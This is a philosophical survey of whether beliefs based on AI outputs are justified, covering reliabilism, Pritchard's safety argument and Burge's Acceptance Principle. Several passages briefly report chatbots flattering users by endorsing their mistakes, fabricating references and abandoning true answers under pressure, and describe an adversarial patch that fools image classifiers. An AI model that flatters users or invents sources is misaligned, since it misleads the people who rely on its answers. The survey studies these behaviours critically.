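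The surgeon built Truetemp's device to produce true beliefs. If Truetemp's beliefs are still unjustified, a design aimed at truth is also not enough to justify belief, at least for someone who doesn't know about the design.

### Which process is it?

Only a kind of process can be reliable, since a single event has no success rate. But every belief results from many kinds of process at once. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which kind to assess the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman gave the standard statement of it in 1998.

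Suppose a nurse asks the text predictor about a dose that a regulator changed last week. The model is right on 80% of all questions, 99% of questions about doses, and 30% of questions about doses that have changed since its training. If a belief is justified only when the process behind it is right at least 95% of the time, the nurse's belief is justified if the process is described as "this model on drug doses", but not if it is described as "this model" or "this model on recently changed doses". The process could even be described as "this model, on this question, today", which happens only once and so has a success rate of either 100% or 0%.

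Goldman saw the difficulty in 1979. He observed that people ordinarily sort processes broadly, and suggested that the relevant processes should accept inputs with any content. This would exclude the process of believing whatever the Pope asserts, because its inputs are only beliefs about what the Pope asserts. Goldman thought that this process would not justify the resulting beliefs even if the Pope were infallible. Believing whatever a particular chatbot asserts has the same form, so the suggestion would exclude it too. The nurse's process would then have to be something like "believing what one reads", and the chatbot's own record would hardly matter. That seems a good reason to reject the suggestion for sources of this kind.

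Beddor mentions two other ways to sort processes. Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson use people's everyday classifications. This works well for vision and memory, but people have no settled everyday categories for how a language model works, and many would probably describe using either the lookup system or the text predictor as "asking AI". The other approach sorts processes by the features that causally affect what the person believes.

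A causal approach is more promising for language models if it counts the model, and not only the user, as part of the process. Questions about Einstein's birthday and about a stranger's would then belong to different kinds. Where a system is used can matter too. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes IBM's cancer system Watson for Oncology, which had success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or closely matched the local doctors' best judgment.

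A pure reliabilist can therefore still need evidence about how the system works. A track record gives the system's accuracy on whatever group of questions the testers chose, but finding out which questions belong in the same group requires some knowledge of the mechanism or much more testing.

### Design plans and functions

Alvin Plantinga argued in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) that reliabilism leaves out design. In one of his examples, a brain lesion causes its victim to believe, among many absurdities, that he has a brain lesion. The process behind that last belief always produces a truth, but only because of a malfunction, and Plantinga denies that the belief has warrant. He requires that the believer's faculties work properly, in the kind of environment that suits them, according to a good design plan aimed at truth. The designer could be God or evolution. The Internet Encyclopedia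 of Philosophy classes this as a version of reliabilism, since the plan must also produce mostly true beliefs.

The aim at truth matters because faculties can work properly for other ends. A seriously ill person may believe, against the odds, that she will recover, and that belief may help her recover. Plantinga's conditions apply to the believer, but one could extend them to sources of information. A chatbot trained to win raters' approval would then be more like the patient's optimism than her eyesight, even if the answers raters approved were usually true.

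Donald Davidson's Swampman is a standard objection to Plantinga's account of warrant. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact duplicate of a nearby man. The duplicate has no designer and no evolutionary history, so nothing in him has a proper function, yet he sees trees as well as the original does. If he has warrant for believing a tree is in front of him, warrant does not require a design plan. A defender of Plantinga can deny that the duplicate has warrant, or say that his eyes acquire a function once they begin to serve him.

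Suppose the lightning duplicates the hospital's lookup system instead. On the first day, a nurse would have as much reason to believe the copy as the original. After a month she would have less reason to believe the copy, because the editors maintain only the original. On this view, which Goldman could accept, a system's design matters because it is evidence of how the system will behave when the facts change.

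Simion and Kelp's account of trustworthy AI ties trustworthiness to a system's function. Design also plays a role in this account, but training doesn't have to aim at truth. An artefact can get its function from what its designers intend or from a history of success that explains why people keep using it. If a company builds a language model into a medical question-answering product, the product's function is to answer medical questions correctly, even though the model learned to predict text. The account therefore avoids mistaking a system's training loss for its purpose. But finding out whether the product is disposed to fulfil its function takes the same evidence as finding out whether it is reliable. And a system whose function is to keep people chatting could fulfil that function perfectly while telling them falsehoods.

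### Computational reliabilism

Scientists faced a similar problem with computer simulations before language models became common. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to people if human limitations make it impossible to know every step that matters to its result. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that researchers can still be justified in believing the results of an opaque simulation, as long as the simulation is a reliable process. They call this view computational reliabilism.

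Durán and Formanek add a requirement that Goldman rejects. A researcher who believes that a checking method shows a simulation to be reliable must have reasons for that belief. For example, if a program that supplies random numbers to a simulation of housing segregation is faulty, the results are worthless no matter how well the rest works. The methods that support a simulation therefore need support themselves, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of support ends.

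Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán later extended the view to machine learning and added further indicators, including how well a system draws on existing science and whether other scientists accept its results. Only some of these sources and indicators are based on how the system behaves.

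| Indicator | What people examine | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Whether outputs match measurements or patients' records | Behaviour-based |
| Verification | Whether the code correctly carries out the mathematical model | Mechanism-based |
| Robustness analysis | Whether differently built models agree, and what structure they share | Both |
| Earlier successes and failures | How well the techniques used to build the system worked elsewhere | Mechanism-based, but drawn from other systems' records |
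| Expert knowledge | The builders' choice of assumptions, data and settings, and whether results fall in the expected range | Mostly mechanism-based |
| Use of existing science | Whether the system incorporates accepted theories and concepts | Mechanism-based |
| Scientific debate | Whether other researchers can replicate the results and accept them | Both |

Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness analysis with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one modelling individual people and the other populations linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the population model had 5–10% more people affected. Agreement between models built so differently is some reason to believe the predicted timing. Agreement between two chatbots trained on much the same text would be a weaker reason to believe their answer.

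The history of failures includes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Durán mentions poor testing, cryptic error messages and the lack of a backup safety mechanism. An engineer who finds the same practices in a new system has reason to doubt it even before it produces a wrong output.

Durán applies the indicators to the network that sorted faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with about 95% accuracy. Its developers used some 1,850 photographs. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had not just memorised arbitrary labels in the original test. Durán nevertheless calls it unreliable, a harsher verdict than the one in the survey with Pozzi. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used no knowledge of either.

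One could read this as a prediction that the network would do worse on a larger and more varied set of faces, which Durán suspects it would. But if it stayed 95% accurate everywhere, it would be reliable in Goldman's sense, and the remaining complaint would be that it is bad science. Durán seems to use the indicators both as evidence that a track record will continue and as standards for what scientists should accept. Goldman's theory supports only the first use.

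Reliability may not be enough to justify acting on a system's result. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that reliability can justify a doctor in believing an opaque system's result, but that the doctor must still work out what is desirable for the patient.

### The person reading the output

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) criticize Durán and Formanek on the grounds that a person holds the belief, so the process that produces it includes the person as well as the machine. They give the example of a rescue robot whose screen may label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may think this leaves no doubt, while somebody who knows the system's limits will be more careful.

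Suppose the robot reports 100 doors and 90 of them are real. The novice believes all 100 reports and is right 90% of the time. An expert recognises eight of the ten errors, believes the other 92 reports and is right about 98% of the time. The robot's accuracy is the same in both cases, but the expert's way of forming beliefs is much more reliable.

Users can also misunderstand what an accurate output measures. Durán cites a network that rated asthma patients at low risk from pneumonia. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected differences in the care patients had received. Doctors assumed it compared patients under the same care, and it was misleading for that comparison.

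Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the rate needed for justification rises with the stakes. For example, you may know well enough that your bank opens on Saturdays if a mistake would cost you a small fine, but not if it would ruin you. Philosophers disagree about whether practical stakes can affect knowledge. Either way, a single rate would treat rare, serious errors the same as trivial ones. Since most users cannot assess a system themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. Their version of computational reliabilism does not require full transparency, but certifiers would need more than a test score. They would also need a "construction model", which describes the system's main components and design choices and the problems its developers foresee.

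### Networks of trust in science

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that reliability is the wrong thing to look for, or at least not enough for science. No member of a large research team can check everything the others do, so scientists have to trust their colleagues to be honest and careful, not merely rely on them. They can use an instrument they don't understand because somebody else understands it and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that no such person exists for an essentially opaque AI system, so scientists who use one have nobody to trust for its results.

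Koskinen says that Durán and Formanek describe scientists' practice well, but that they don't distinguish trust from reliance or say who is responsible for the opaque steps. Testing does not fully make up for this. Researchers once printed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers report a toaster whatever else was in the picture. Koskinen observes that a scientist would notice if a program called a seagull a toaster, but might well miss a subtler mistake.

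Some philosophers have replied that nobody has to understand the whole system. *Of Opaque Oracles* uses AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein shapes, as a counterexample from scientific practice, and argues that relying on an opaque system does not require trust in Koskinen's sense. Peters argued in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) that developers can be responsible for how an opaque system works, and that methods for explaining AI can supply public reasons for its outputs. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) holds that AlphaFold's predictions are scientific knowledge although they are opaque and nobody has tested each one by experiment. It accepts that predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they can be derived from established principles, so it gives up the claim that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

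Koskinen's standard seems too strict if it requires one person or team to understand every relevant step. Patients trust surgeons who can't explain everything that happens under anaesthesia. But the replies to it don't remove the need to trust people. Laboratories can compare a predicted protein structure with a measured one, and a hospital can check a chatbot's doses against official guidance. Anyone who relies on these checks without repeating them trusts that whoever ran them chose fair cases and reported the failures.

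## Can a source be right almost always and still not deserve trust?

Reliabilists judge a source by how often it is right. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that people deciding whether to trust a source should ask how easily it could have been wrong. He grants that generative AI is highly likely to give accurate answers, but denies that anyone should trust it as a source of information.

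### Pritchard's argument

Pritchard thinks a chatbot cannot earn the kind of trust people give a friend, because it doesn't understand its own output and so can't believe it. His main argument concerns the trust people place in objects such as cars and parachutes. It relies on the idea of safety, which here has nothing to do with AI safety. An outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. A belief is safe if, given how the person formed it, it could not easily have been false. The argument runs as follows:

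1. A source of information deserves trust only if its outputs are safe.
2. A source can have a very high success rate without its outputs being safe.
3. Generative AI is indifferent to truth, so even its true outputs could easily have been false.
4. Therefore generative AI does not deserve trust, however often it is right.

Pritchard adds that knowledge also requires safety. If so, someone who believes a true answer only because a chatbot gave it does not know that it is true.

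Pritchard argues that something can usually succeed without being safe. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. He thinks nobody would trust it, which seems right, but perhaps only because one failure in 100 jumps is far too many. If a skydiver instead picked at random from a batch of 100 parachutes, of which 99 were perfect and one would never open, the risk would also be 1%. The skydiver would have no obvious reason to prefer the batch to the flawed design. Pritchard points out that skydivers carry a reserve so that a fatal failure could not easily happen. But a reserve also lowers the failure rate. If each chute fails independently on 1% of jumps, both fail on only one jump in 10,000.

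Suppose a lottery ticket has one chance in ten million of winning. Someone who concludes from the odds that it has lost is almost certainly right, but Pritchard denies that she knows it. She could know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper. The ticket would have won if just a few coloured balls had fallen differently, whereas a newspaper that takes great care over lottery results could not easily print the wrong ones.

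Suppose, though, that a newspaper misprints one football score in 100,000. Readers still seem to know the scores they read there, although those beliefs are false 100 times as often as beliefs based on the lottery odds. Safety therefore seems to be more than a low failure rate. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026) explains Pritchard's distinction between how likely an event is and how close it is: an unlikely event can still be close if a small change would bring it about.

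But a hospital choosing between two sources of drug doses would surely prefer the one that is wrong once in ten million answers. The lottery case may show that knowledge requires safety without showing that reliance does. Safety matters more to the hospital if conditions might change, because a small change could turn an answer that was nearly wrong into an error.

### Safety and failure rates

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, brings safety closer to a failure rate by counting a possible error as close if its probability, where people use the system, is above some threshold. Suppose a program detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays but also labels every SARS patient as having Covid. Its Covid diagnoses can be safe in a hospital that almost never sees SARS. But if a fifth of the patients it flags at a hospital have SARS, even its correct diagnoses there are unsafe, because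 it could easily have given the same output for a SARS patient.

If closeness works like this, an answer is safe when answers of the same kind, in the same setting, are seldom wrong. Safety and reliability then differ only in how finely one sorts the cases, which is the generality problem again. Pritchard's verdict on the lottery would not follow from Vandenburgh's threshold, since a one-in-ten-million chance of error is below any sensible threshold. But chatbots make mistakes far more often, so the disagreement matters less for them.

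Whether the text predictor's answer is safe depends on the question. Its answer about Einstein's birthday is probably safe, because a slightly different question or training text would not change it. Its answer about a stranger's birthday is unsafe even if it happens to be right. Pritchard's conclusion about generative AI as a whole therefore seems too broad.

A thermometer is indifferent to truth, but its readings can be safe because its mechanism ties them to the temperature. Pritchard himself compares chatbots to thermometers when he denies that chatbots have beliefs. So even if he replied that indifference to truth affects every answer a chatbot gives, the safety of those answers would still depend on how firmly its mechanism ties them to the facts.

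A source can pass a test even when its answers are only weakly connected to the truth. Vandenburgh discusses Covid detectors trained on X-rays of infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another. The detectors learned to use differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. They did well on test images from the same collections, but worse on images that researchers made by combining healthy lungs with backgrounds from infected patients' X-rays.

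Using an irrelevant feature does not always make a model unsafe. In another of Vandenburgh's examples, a model has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which is also 0 or 1. It calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and reports 1 if *z* is above 0.5. When *x* is 0, *z* is 0, and when *x* is 1, *z* is either 1 or 1.3, so *y* can change *z* but never the answer.

### Measuring how close an error is

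One way to look for unsafe answers is to reword the questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded four sets of factual and mathematical questions and tested 13 models on them. They removed the randomness from the models' choice of words, so that only the new wording could change an answer. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five percentage points, but individual results changed much more. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of one set right in the original wording, and 38.4% when the researchers took its most common result across all wordings. The result (right, wrong or not attempted) still differed for about 14% of the questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Larger models and models that reasoned at length were more consistent, so the newest models may vary less.

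The text predictor could have the same problem despite its score of 990. Suppose testers write ten versions of every question, and the model gets a different ten questions wrong in each version. It scores 99% every time, but it gets only 900 questions right in all ten versions.

Testers can also ask a question repeatedly to see whether the answer varies, but this misses errors that a model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for these stable errors, which they defined as wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many stable ones. Different models seldom shared stable errors. For example, only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's stable errors were also stable errors of Llama3.1-70B. Comparing models can therefore expose some errors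 that repeated questioning misses.

A true answer can also be stable but unsafe. On the day before a regulator halves a dose, the text predictor may give the current dose every time, however the question is worded. That answer is right, but it would have been wrong if the regulator had acted a day earlier. Testers can find such cases only by changing the facts while keeping the question the same.

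Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, using models that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. One of them, SlideChat, answered 74.82% of multiple-choice questions correctly with the slide and 74.41% without it. Substituting a different slide made no measurable difference either. The language model underlying SlideChat scored only 43.52% without slides, so SlideChat had apparently learned patterns in the questions and answers during its further training. Its score is no evidence that its answers would change if the tissue were different.

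### Does Pritchard's evidence describe current systems?

Pritchard gives three reasons to think generative AI is indifferent to truth. It invents sources, it withdraws false statements as soon as a user objects, and it can misdescribe an image after changes too small for people to see.

Many systems still invented sources in 2026, at least when they could not search the web. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that the share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, depending on the model. Among five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half the time. Declining to answer is evidence against complete indifference to truth, though only two of the 26 models did it.

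*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that several open models released in 2026 gave far more references than their 2025 predecessors, including more fake ones. It suggests that developers had trained these models to cite documents they found by searching, and that the models kept citing when they had no search tool. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that even systems that could search the web invented some references.

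A model's readiness to retract its answers is weaker evidence. Pritchard reasons that neither a confused speaker nor a liar would back down so easily, but models also give up true answers. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) tested models in discussions where other AI agents argued for false answers. GPT-OSS-120B and HY3 both knew 85% of the facts beforehand. Against three opponents, GPT-OSS-120B ended with the false answer on 80% of the facts it had known, and HY3 on 25%. A retraction is therefore a poor sign that the original answer was false. It does suggest that some answers are fragile, which helps Pritchard's case, but much more for GPT-OSS-120B than for HY3.

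Fragility also varies between answers that a model supports equally strongly. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, describe a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. They used the internal states of 12 models to estimate how well each answer would hold up if the model assumed other statements it had not ruled out. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, among answers with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more, on average, when challenged in conversation.

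Pritchard's evidence about images is the weakest. It comes from a 2019 study by Su and colleagues, who changed the output of image classifiers by altering a single pixel. Classifiers are not generative models, and the researchers chose the pixel to cause errors. Vandenburgh argues that such attacks make a source unsafe only where attackers are likely. Someone could disguise a mule as a zebra, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know they are looking at zebras. SlideChat, which scored as well without the slide as with it, would have been a better example for Pritchard.

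Pritchard accepts that someone who checks a chatbot's answers can gain knowledge, because her belief then has independent support. A nurse who gets a dose from the text predictor and finds the same dose in the official guidance could not easily be wrong. If a product looked up every dose in the guidance before displaying it, her belief would be about as safe as if she had checked the dose herself. Pritchard leaves open that developers could make AI safe enough to trust, and a product like this may already be safe for questions about doses.

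### Rare but serious errors

In a 2020 video talk, Paul Humphreys raised another problem for reliabilism. An error can be too rare to affect a system's success rate but serious enough that people should stop regarding the system as reliable. Humphreys called these "statistically insignificant but serious errors". *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) illustrates the problem with a face-recognition system that police use to identify suspects. The system has an excellent record but then identifies the wrong person. If that is its only mistake in 10,000 cases, its success rate is still 99.99%, but on Humphreys's view there are now grounds to stop calling it reliable.

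Durán also describes the Ariane 5 rocket that destroyed itself in 1996 after a fault about 37 seconds into its flight. Its engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4. The software failed when converting a value for the rocket's horizontal velocity to a 16-bit whole number, because the value exceeded the maximum of 32,767. The software had worked on Ariane 4, whose flights did not produce such a large value, so more of those flights would not have revealed the fault. According to Durán, formal verification, a mathematical check of the code, would have found it.

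Durán accepts that such errors are a challenge for reliabilists, but denies that a single error is always enough reason to stop calling a system reliable. The right response depends on what caused the error.

| Cause | Example | Durán's response |
|---|---|---|
| A random fault | The error does not recur when someone runs the program again | Keep the verdict |
| Changed conditions | A face-recognition system meets people in surgical masks | Suspend the verdict until the old conditions return or developers extend the method |
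| Bad grounds for calling the system reliable | A network sorts faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" using facial traits alone | Adopt better grounds and revise the verdict to fit them |
| A missing consideration | NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient as misusing drugs because her pets' prescriptions were in her name | Have the relevant experts examine the case, and let their judgment override the earlier verdict |

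The test for random faults works poorly for chatbots. Durán proposes running the program at least twice under similar conditions and treating a serious error that recurs as systematic. If a chatbot invents a court case on one attempt in 15, a second run usually won't repeat the error, so the test would miss that the chatbot's tendency to invent cases is not just bad luck.

Durán's other responses mostly narrow the claim of reliability. The face-recognition system remains reliable for uncovered faces, for example, and BenevolentAI's recommendation of baricitinib remains reliable for patients without immune deficiencies. This is a sensible way to learn from an error, but it often comes too late for the person the error harmed. Durán concedes that these conditions will probably not cover every case, but objects that Humphreys seems to expect more than any theory of justification can provide.

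A reliabilist can accept Humphreys's point about serious errors by separating belief from action, as Durán and Jongsma do. The police might be justified in believing that a match is correct, but not in arresting someone because of the match alone. Smart, James and colleagues similarly argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020) that reliability does not provide moral justification in some high-stakes uses of machine learning.

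Pritchard and Humphreys both object to judging a source by its average score, which doesn't show how easily its right answers could have been wrong or how much harm its wrong answers could do. The two medical systems each got ten questions wrong. A hospital would want to know whether those errors were missing entries, which a nurse would notice at once, or tenfold overdoses that looked like any other answer. It would also want to know how many of the 990 questions answered correctly a system would still get right if the wording or the guidance changed. The hospital would have to examine individual errors and vary both the questions and the facts to find out, because a longer test would only make the average more precise.

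## Are we entitled to take an AI system at its word?

A hospital can examine a system's errors one by one, but people rarely check each other this way. If you ask a stranger where she grew up and she says "Spokane", you will probably believe her, though you know nothing about her honesty. Graham uses this exchange in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* to introduce an old dispute. Followers of David Hume think you should suspend judgment until you have some reason to consider her sincere and competent. Followers of Thomas Reid think you may believe her unless you have a reason not to.

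Tyler Burge sides with Reid. If he is right and his view covers chatbots, a user is entitled to believe a chatbot's answer without knowing the chatbot's track record or anything about its mechanism, as long as nothing counts against the answer.

### The Acceptance Principle

The central claim of Burge's 1993 article "Content Preservation" is that a person is entitled to accept any intelligible message that presents something as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge calls this the Acceptance Principle, and Begby's review of Burge's 2013 collection, *Cognition through Understanding*, quotes it in full.

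Burge supports the principle mainly by pointing to ordinary practice. Children believe what adults tell them long before they can judge anyone's reliability, and it would be odd to say they have no right to any of those beliefs. He treats the principle as a starting point and even wonders, admitting some exaggeration, whether it could ever settle the matter for anyone over eleven.

A reliabilist could accept the same principle simply because most of what people say is true. Burge requires reliability too, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* stresses that he thinks no entitlement consists purely in reliability. The capacity that produces the belief must also be working properly, and it needs to be reliable only in the kind of environment that shaped it.

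A capacity can work normally and still fail. Graham gives the example of a healthy tick that searches for blood as well as any tick can and still goes hungry. A careful listener may likewise believe a lie. On Burge's account, a capacity for forming beliefs has the function of forming true ones. A person is entitled to a belief when that capacity is working normally on the occasion and is reliable in normal conditions, which are roughly the conditions that explain how the capacity came to be what it is. Similarly, people judge a heart by how it pumps inside a body, not outside one. For understanding speech, normal conditions include those in which language evolved and those in which each person learned to talk.

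It follows that someone can be entitled to believe an unreliable source. A traveller in a town of habitual liars is entitled to believe the first directions she gets, because she understands them and has no reason for suspicion. Someone who mistakes a chatbot's message for a colleague's is in much the same position and, on Burge's account, is entitled to believe it even if the chatbot is often wrong.

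According to Graham, in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, Burge thinks a hearer can be entitled to a true belief and still lack knowledge, because knowledge also depends on the warrant of the people who passed the claim on. If a colleague correctly guesses a dose, the nurse who believes him may be entitled to her belief, but she does not know the dose.

In 1993, Burge argued that testimony can sometimes give a hearer a priori warrant, meaning warrant whose force does not come from sense experience. For example, a pupil who took Pythagoras's theorem on a teacher's word could know it a priori. Burge withdrew this claim in the postscript to his 2013 collection, where he concedes that hearing or reading the words always contributes something to the warrant, so the warrant is at least slightly empirical. He kept the Acceptance Principle and still holds that it rests on the nature of reason,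 not on statistics about how often people speak truly. A chatbot's high accuracy would therefore not be enough to bring it under the principle.

### From intelligible words to truth

Burge's argument for the principle has three steps:

1. Intelligible speech or writing indicates propositional thought, which is thought that something is the case.
2. Propositional thought indicates a rational source, one that forms beliefs and intentions for reasons.
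3. Other things being equal, people can rely on a rational source to present the truth.

Each step allows exceptions. The move from rationality to truth is the hardest to accept, because lying is often rational. A salesman who hides a fault in a car may serve his own interests well. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. On this view, a liar's reason partly conflicts with its own function, even when the lie benefits him. Hearers may presume that a speaker's reason is free of this conflict unless they have evidence otherwise.

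Graham doubts this reply, because your reason may have the function of giving you an accurate picture of the world but not of giving me one. He borrows a comparison from David Owens, in which someone who believes against the evidence because the belief is comforting is to that extent irrational, but someone who takes a nap instead of a walk because she wants rest more than fresh air is not. Telling a lie is an action, so a liar with good reasons seems more like the person who takes the nap.

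Graham also points out that a capacity can have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's alarm system may raise more false alarms than true ones and still keep rabbits alive. It is also unclear whether a rational speaker's beliefs must be mostly true. People learn much of what they report by seeing it, and by 2003 Burge himself had given up the view that perception must be reliable in normal conditions.

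Graham nevertheless accepts the Acceptance Principle and agrees that people are mostly sincere, but he defends the principle on empirical grounds. If the right to believe others comes from the nature of reason, it extends to every rational source, including a Martian or what Graham calls an "intelligent blob". If it comes from facts about human social life, someone would have to show that similar facts hold for chatbots.

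### Where the argument fails for language models

Many philosophers would object to the inference from intelligible words to thought. Magnus denies that chatbots have beliefs in the usual sense. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and argues that their outputs are literally meaningless. On this view, users make-believe that the outputs have meanings. Mallory thinks users can still gain knowledge through this "quasi-testimony", and connects it with the way scientists learn from instruments. But the Acceptance Principle would then not justify users in believing a chatbot, because it covers only messages that a hearer actually understands. Their warrant would have to come from another source, as it does when they read a thermometer.

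Chatbots would not refute Burge even if they had no thoughts, because he regards intelligibility as a sign of thought that can mislead, much as smoke can mislead us about fire when it comes from a stage machine.

We can't easily settle whether language models think, but it is harder to deny outright when some systems discover new proofs. Burge also expects a rational source to perceive, to remember and to correct its mistakes, and a model with a search engine and other tools can do a little of this.

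The step from rationality to truth fails more clearly. Burge presumes that speakers tell the truth unless some special interest interferes, because presenting the truth is part of what reason is for. But a model trained to win raters' approval may endorse a user's mistake without any interference, because its training rewarded such answers. So even someone who grants that a chatbot reasons has no general ground to presume that it will tell the truth.

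The presumption would have a stronger basis for a model whose developers had rewarded only correct answers. But a user who relied on this fact would have a reason for believing the model, and Burge's entitlement is not meant to require one.

### Borrowed rationality

A defender of the chatbot could reply that the people who wrote its training text are a rational source behind its words. Burge's wording leaves some room for this. He writes that the expression of a thought presupposes "some source" in a system that interacts with the world, and this source need not be whatever produced the words on the screen.

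The reply works well for the lookup system in the medical example. Its answer is an entry that a pharmacist wrote, and the software only delivers it. A patient who believes the entry is taking the pharmacist's word, which the Acceptance Principle covers.

The text predictor does not pass on anyone's words, and may give a dose for a kind of patient that no author discussed. Burge compares testimony to memory because each can preserve a belief together with its warrant. A language model may do something similar with Einstein's birthday, which well-informed people have written down many times. When it makes up a stranger's birthday, there is no warrant to preserve. The two answers read alike, so a reader cannot tell which one has a source just by understanding them.

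The company that built the model is another possible source, since its engineers are rational and designed the product to answer questions. But they have not considered the individual answers, and companies commonly display a warning that their chatbots' answers may be wrong, so those companies are not presenting every answer as true.

### Does a chatbot assert anything?

People who make a statement usually have to answer for it. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They argue that a model that has only been pretrained does not meet the first requirement, and that a model fine-tuned for correctness may meet it but still does not assert anything, because it cannot be sanctioned.

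A nurse who keeps telling colleagues the wrong doses stands to lose their respect and perhaps her job. One could object that developers retrain models that give false answers and users abandon them, and that these are similar penalties. But retraining a model seems more like recalibrating a thermometer than penalizing a person.

Burge's principle applies to assertions, reports, descriptions and other ways of presenting something as true. Graham notes that it excludes guesses and suggestions, because people do not typically use them to express beliefs. Burge thinks hearers normally recognise from the grammar that a speaker is presenting something as true, since people use plain declarative sentences to do so. But a chatbot may use the same kind of sentence for a well-supported answer and for something closer to a guess, so a reader can infer much less from the grammar.

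Butlin and Viebahn also consider "proxy assertions", which AI systems can generate on behalf of people. If a hospital publishes the text predictor's answers under its own name and accepts responsibility for them, patients can take the hospital's word and complain to the hospital if an answer is wrong. But on Burge's account, a patient comes to know the dose only if the claim has enough warrant. The hospital would still need its own grounds for believing the answers, such as test results or a pharmacist's review.

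### Knowing that it is a machine

The Acceptance Principle does not apply when there are stronger reasons for doubt. A user who knows how developers train language models may have such reasons, but users probably lose the default right before they learn this. Burge holds that people may presume the conditions of a conversation are normal until they have reason to think otherwise. People developed their understanding of speech among other people, so learning that no person is speaking seems to be a reason to think conditions are not normal, even for a user who has never heard of next-word prediction.

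A user who loses the default right to believe an answer can still believe it, but needs a reason to, as Jennifer Lackey would require from the start. A good track record could be such a reason.

Some people may eventually be exceptions, because normal conditions include those in which a person learned to speak, and some children may now learn partly from chatbots. For them, chatbots might be part of the normal conditions for understanding language. They would still be entitled to believe chatbots only if believing what they were told reliably led to the truth in those conditions.

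### Burge on computers

Burge discussed machines directly in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). Duede and Davey explain and extend his argument in "Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity" (2024). The argument concerns Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1977 proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 graphs (diagrams of points joined by lines), and a supercomputer took over a month to confirm that each graph could be coloured with four colours. The proof is too long for anyone to check by hand.

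The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded in 1979 that the four-color theorem rests partly on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. This premise is empirical, so believing the theorem would be like believing a laboratory instrument's reading.

Burge disagreed, and compared the computer to memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may recall proving a smaller result she needs. She does not test her memory before going on, and her published proof does not include the reliability of her memory as a premise. Memory is a resource for reasoning, and she is entitled to rely on it unless something suggests it is faulty. A thermometer is different because trusting it goes beyond reasoning.

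Burge counted Appel and Haken's computer as a resource for reasoning. It did what they would have done by hand, but much faster. At any moment they could in principle have said which graph it was considering and what it was doing with it. Duede and Davey call a process like this mathematically transparent. Burge concluded that Appel and Haken were entitled to accept the printouts without first having evidence that the computer was reliable, though evidence of a malfunction would have removed the entitlement. Engineers still had to test the machine to make sure it carried out the intended reasoning, but in his view those tests are not part of the grounds for the theorem.

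He did not extend this entitlement to every machine or person that produces correct mathematics. He describes a mathematical genius whose explanations are too obscure for anyone to follow. If the genius has a strong enough track record, other people have inductive warrant for believing the results, which means support from past cases, but they do not have the kind of warrant that Appel and Haken had. A language model that announces theorems without proofs resembles the genius more than the 1977 computer. People may have even less warrant for believing the model, since the genius is at least a rational speaker whose word they might accept by default.

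Burge described the entitlement to accept the printouts as a priori. His later change of mind presumably affects this claim, because someone has to read the printouts. The contrast between the computer and the genius still holds, because it depends on whether people understand what the source is doing.

### An opaque network and a proof checker

Duede and Davey imagine a mathematician who trains a neural network to distinguish graphs that can be coloured with four colours from graphs that need more. The network has never misclassified a graph. When the mathematician gives it Appel and Haken's 1,834 graphs, it classifies them all as four-colourable in about a minute. Duede and Davey think this would give the mathematician strong inductive support for the four-colour theorem, but not mathematical knowledge, because nobody knows what procedure the network followed.

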